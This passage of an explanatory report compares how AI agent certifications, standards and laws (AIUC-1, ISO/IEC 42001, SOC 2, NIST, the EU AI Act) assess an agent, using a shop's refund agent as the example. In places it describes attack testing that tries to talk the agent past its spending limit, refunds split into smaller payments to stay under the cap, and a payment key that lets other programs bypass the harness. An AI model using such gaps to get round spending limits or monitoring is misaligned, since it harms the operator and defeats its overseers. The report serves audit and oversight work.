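The path to a certificate has four stages after scoping, according to Schellman and Fin:

1. AIUC's team and the company compare the company's policies, technical documentation, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard.
2. The company closes the gaps and supplies evidence.
3. Testers attack the agent and check for hallucinations and unsafe tool calls, and the company fixes weaknesses they find.
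4. The auditor completes the report, and AIUC issues the certificate.

Schellman says AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks. That is long enough to inspect a control's design and test it with attacks, but short for establishing that the control has operated, since the review period for a SOC 2 Type 2 report usually lasts several months. A new AIUC-1 certificate is therefore closer to a Type 1 report with an attack test added. The company's later evidence can show more about operation if the auditor draws it from the whole year rather than the week before renewal.

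Like Schellman, the certification body BSI offers the auditor's part of this process. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls this part the "Operational Controls Audit" and says it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, so BSI's name on a report doesn't mean that BSI tested the agent by attacking it. The dispute about AIUC's several roles is mainly about those tests.

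ElevenLabs says it is the first voice AI company with the AIUC-1 certificate. Intercom announced one too, for its customer service agent Fin, which does the same kind of work as the refund agent. Intercom describes itself as a founding technical contributor to the standard, so its praise for AIUC-1 is not independent.

Keeping the certificate requires regular work. In the January version, five controls require outside tests at least every three months: one for tool calls, one for hallucinations and three for different kinds of harmful or unwanted output. The April wording of the logging control has a 12-month cycle. At the 2,000 runs a month assumed earlier, if the shop's engineers introduce a fault the day after a quarterly test, the refund agent could make about 6,000 runs before the next test.

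C002 and E004 are meant to cover that interval by requiring the operator to test, document and approve changes that "require formal review", but the operator decides which changes those are. The shop would probably submit a new payment key for review. It might well not submit a change to a few words in the description of `issue_refund`, even though that change affected when the agent pays.

In its submission to financial authorities, AIUC proposed a stricter approach for banks. It recommends reassessing an agent after near misses and changes to transaction authority or customer population, as well as after changes to technical settings. It prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one, provided the institution can show which parts the change didn't affect. If a change took the agent outside its approved limits, the institution would have to reconsider whether to use it. These are recommendations,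 so a buyer can't assume that every certified vendor follows them.

AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Intercom. AIUC supplied the Financial Stability Board with the release of 15 July 2026. The item numbers in AIUC's refund example match those in the earlier wording, but a requirement can change while keeping the same number. Two certificates from different quarters may therefore rest on different criteria. AIUC recommends that an assurance record give the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, and any open findings, all of which a bank can request from the shop.

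### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The certificate applies to that management system. Sensiba, an audit firm, says ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation governs AI, while AIUC-1 concerns how a specific agent performs.

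Parts of the standard can lead an auditor to look at the agent itself. Under one control in its annex, the organisation decides when to keep event logs and must keep them at least while the system is in use. An auditor may well open the refund agent's logs to check that the shop follows its own decision. But she would be using the agent as a sample of how the shop manages its systems, and another auditor might pick the product-recommendation system instead and never see the refund agent.

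A SOC 2 report can come closer still, because the accountant tests named controls and, for Type 2, tests them over a period. The logical access criteria cover who may reach which data and functions, with attention to least privilege. The change management criteria cover how the company authorizes, tests and approves changes. These criteria are not specific to agents, but the access criteria apply to an agent's credentials as they do to any other accounts and keys.

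The company writes the list of controls that the accountant tests. One shop might list "the payment provider refuses agent refunds above $100", and another might list only "managers review access every quarter". Both could get a clean report. To find out whether a report covers the agent, a reader has to check the description of the system and the list of tests, which usually take up most of the report. If neither mentions the agent, the report is evidence only about the rest of the company.

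Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. He expects AIUC-1 auditors to face the same pressure.

### One spending limit under three schemes

Suppose the shop limits the agent to $100 per refund and $3,000 in any 24 hours. The three examinations would treat these limits differently:

| Question | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2 |
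|---|---|---|---|
| Does a limit exist? | The auditor inspects the configuration (D003.2) | The auditor checks that the shop assessed the risk and chose a control | The auditor checks, if the shop lists the limit as a control |
| Does anyone try a $101 refund? | Probably, in the tool-call tests (D004) | No | Possibly, to test a listed control |
| Does anyone try two $75 refunds on one order? | If the tester thinks of it or the taxonomy includes it | No | Only if the listed control covers totals |
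| Does anyone try to talk the agent round? | Yes | No | No, in the ordinary case |
| Does anyone check past months? | The call records allow it, but the typical evidence doesn't require a full check | The auditor looks for reviews and corrections | Yes, usually by sampling |
| Who set the figure of $100? | The shop | The shop | The shop |

All three could miss the fault in the payment key from the earlier finding. The harness holds refunds above $100, but the key itself has no limit, and two other programs can read it.

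An AIUC-1 auditor who receives the harness's settings sees a limit of $100. A tester then spends an afternoon trying to extract $5,000 through the chat, and the harness blocks every attempt. Both results are correct, but neither covers the other two programs, which could use the key without going through the harness. The tester would find this fault only by sending requests directly to the payment provider or asking for the provider's own settings.

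An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might find the entry "key limited to $500" in the shop's risk register, with an owner and a date of last review. The entry shows a working process, but the key may not actually have that limit. If the owner checked the shop's documentation instead of the provider's settings, each yearly audit would miss any error.

The SOC 2 auditor is most likely to notice the two extra programs, because she routinely reviews access to secrets. She might report that the programs don't need to read the key. She would have less reason to ask how much money can be paid out with the key, unless the shop had listed that amount as a control.

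A bank that receives all three documents could therefore still know nothing about the key's limit. The provider's export of the key's settings would show the limit in one page, and the bank should ask for that export by name. In its submission, AIUC makes a related distinction between certification, which ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria, and assurance for a deployment, which concerns whether the controls are suitable and work for that use in that environment.

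### Guidance from Singapore, NIST and financial authorities

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework addresses configuration directly. LatticeFlow summarises two of its controls that an auditor could turn into tests, one on human approval and one on testing before deployment.

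The first control requires a person's approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and at thresholds that users set. Its examples of irreversible actions are deletion, external communications and payments, which cover two of the refund agent's three tools. If the agent issued 600 refunds and sent 4,000 emails in a month, staff who had to approve each one would face about 150 requests a day, and the evidence on approval prompts suggests that they would soon stop reading them. The control avoids this by matching the level of approval to the risk. A $100 threshold would fit that rule, but the shop would have to justify that figure.

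The second control is unusually detailed about tool calls. The operator tests whether the agent picks the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, and in the right order. The refund agent, for example, must call `read_order` before `issue_refund`, and a test of the final answer alone would miss a refund that the agent issued before looking up the buyer. The operator also repeats the tests many times in realistic conditions to find rare failures with serious effects. The framework also advises using fixed workflows instead of agents for some tasks, a position close to that of the legal blog Data Protection Report.

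If an organization has adopted the framework, an auditor can use it as a checklist but would still need the organization's own numbers as criteria.

NIST has several projects relevant to agents, which offer guidance rather than certification. In August 2025 it proposed a set of "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its general security catalogue for a particular kind of system. One of the proposed overlays is for single agents and another is for several agents working together. The catalogue already includes least privilege and audit logging, so these overlays would apply well-tested controls to an agent's permissions. In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents. It addresses how a service can tell which agent is calling and on whose authority, the gap that let Ben get his sister's address.

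This work addresses an agent's configuration much more directly than NIST's draft documentation templates, which do not cover whole systems. It also gives an auditor more to test than the joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, which offers general advice to start with low-risk tasks.

Banks may get their own guidance from the Financial Stability Board, which consulted until July 2026 on practices for the responsible use of AI in finance. AIUC says the draft covers least privilege, tool access, transaction controls, approval boundaries and kill switches, but that these are spread across several practices. It suggested a short annex to bring them together. The Board's practices wouldn't bind the shop, but if the bank's supervisor adopted them, the bank might pass the requirements on through its contract, and the shop would have to produce evidence on each.

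### Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most developed law on this subject. Its duties on logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment, access to education and credit scoring. Handling refunds for an online shop isn't on the high-risk list, so these duties don't apply to the refund agent. They would apply if the shop used another agent to rank job applicants and send the rejections.

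Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus changed the high-risk deadlines in 2026 and is now in force. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Before the applicable date, an auditor can use the two articles to prepare an operator but can't report a breach of them.

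Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and follow its operation. The article doesn't list fields that every system must log, so an auditor of the hiring agent would have to argue from these purposes that a log of rejection emails without the applicant's ranking is inadequate. Nobody could trace a faulty ranking from such a log, which makes the argument strong but not conclusive. Under other articles, the companies that provide and deploy the system generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

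Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, which makes the evidence on careless approvals legally relevant. If the hiring agent's approval screen shows only "Send 40 rejections?" and staff click yes within two seconds, an auditor could reasonably doubt that the oversight is effective, even though a person approves every batch.

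The two articles therefore cover an agent's logs and some of its guardrails, but they don't mention tools, credentials or least privilege. A hiring agent might satisfy both articles even if its database account could also read every employee's salary.

For most listed uses, including recruitment, the provider checks its own conformity before it sells the system, without an outside auditor. Authorities can investigate and demand documents later. The provider also has to monitor the system once it is in use. Steptoe reports that the amendment relaxed part of this duty, so that the European Commission must issue guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027 instead of adopting a binding template. Providers of recruitment systems would then have three months before their duties begin. A provider that waits for the template may not have time to add a missing log field, test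 it and collect enough records to show that it works.

### The logging standards in preparation

European and international standards bodies are drafting the detail that Article 12 lacks. The draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* (2026) comes from CEN-CENELEC, the bodies that write standards to support EU law. Its section on record-keeping covers what counts as an event, how to identify the events to log, and how to store and retain them. A separate clause covers continual reassessment of which events to log. This would suit agents well, because when an MCP server adds a tool, the agent can take actions that nobody considered when choosing the log's fields.

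ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging for AI systems in general. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue page for the European draft, describes requirements for secure storage and access controls, and provisions for third-party access. The third-party provisions could save an auditor weeks of negotiation, since the operator would already have planned for outsiders to read the logs. The draft also covers balancing detailed logging against privacy and performance.

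VDE, a German engineering and standards association, outlines a logging standard intended to help providers apply Article 12. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can each trigger a log entry. For an agent, these would correspond roughly to a tool call, a block by a guardrail and a person's approval. If a system logged all three, an auditor could see the blocked $150 refund and the two $75 refunds that followed. The outline also links log entries to design decisions, data flows and governance controls, which could help her work out which version of a rule was in force.

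A trigger determines when the system writes a log entry, but not which component writes it. If the harness logs both the tool call and the approval, a fault in the harness can make both entries wrong. An operator could closely follow a standard that specifies triggers and still have no second component writing log entries.

The letters "pr" mark a draft, so providers can't yet rely on these documents as finished standards. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement only once the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal. An auditor can already borrow ideas from the drafts, but if she uses one as a criterion, her report should give the draft's date, because its clauses may change.

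### American state measures and the White House accord

In the United States, the measures closest to this subject deal more with who audits and certifies AI than with what an auditor checks in an agent. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would have AI auditors enroll with the state and would restrict some conflicts of interest. That could help the bank choose an auditor, but the bill contains no test of a payment key. SB 813, as its sponsor first introduced it in 2025, would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' objection to letting developers hire the bodies that judge them applies to plans of this kind. Such a body might write rules about agents, and how far the bill covered agents would depend on those rules.

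Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A shop that rents Model A needs to know whose systems such an audit covers. If the auditor examines a model developer's safety policies, the findings may help the shop choose a model, but they won't cover the shop's own tools, keys and approval rule. An agent's tool list can change in an afternoon, so even an annual audit that covered the configuration would soon be out of date, and the operator would still need to test after changes.

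On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee; no court can enforce it. An external auditor might examine how one of these companies runs its own agents, including their permissions and network access. The bank would learn nothing about the shop's refund agent from that audit, because the shop didn't sign the accord and configures its agent itself.
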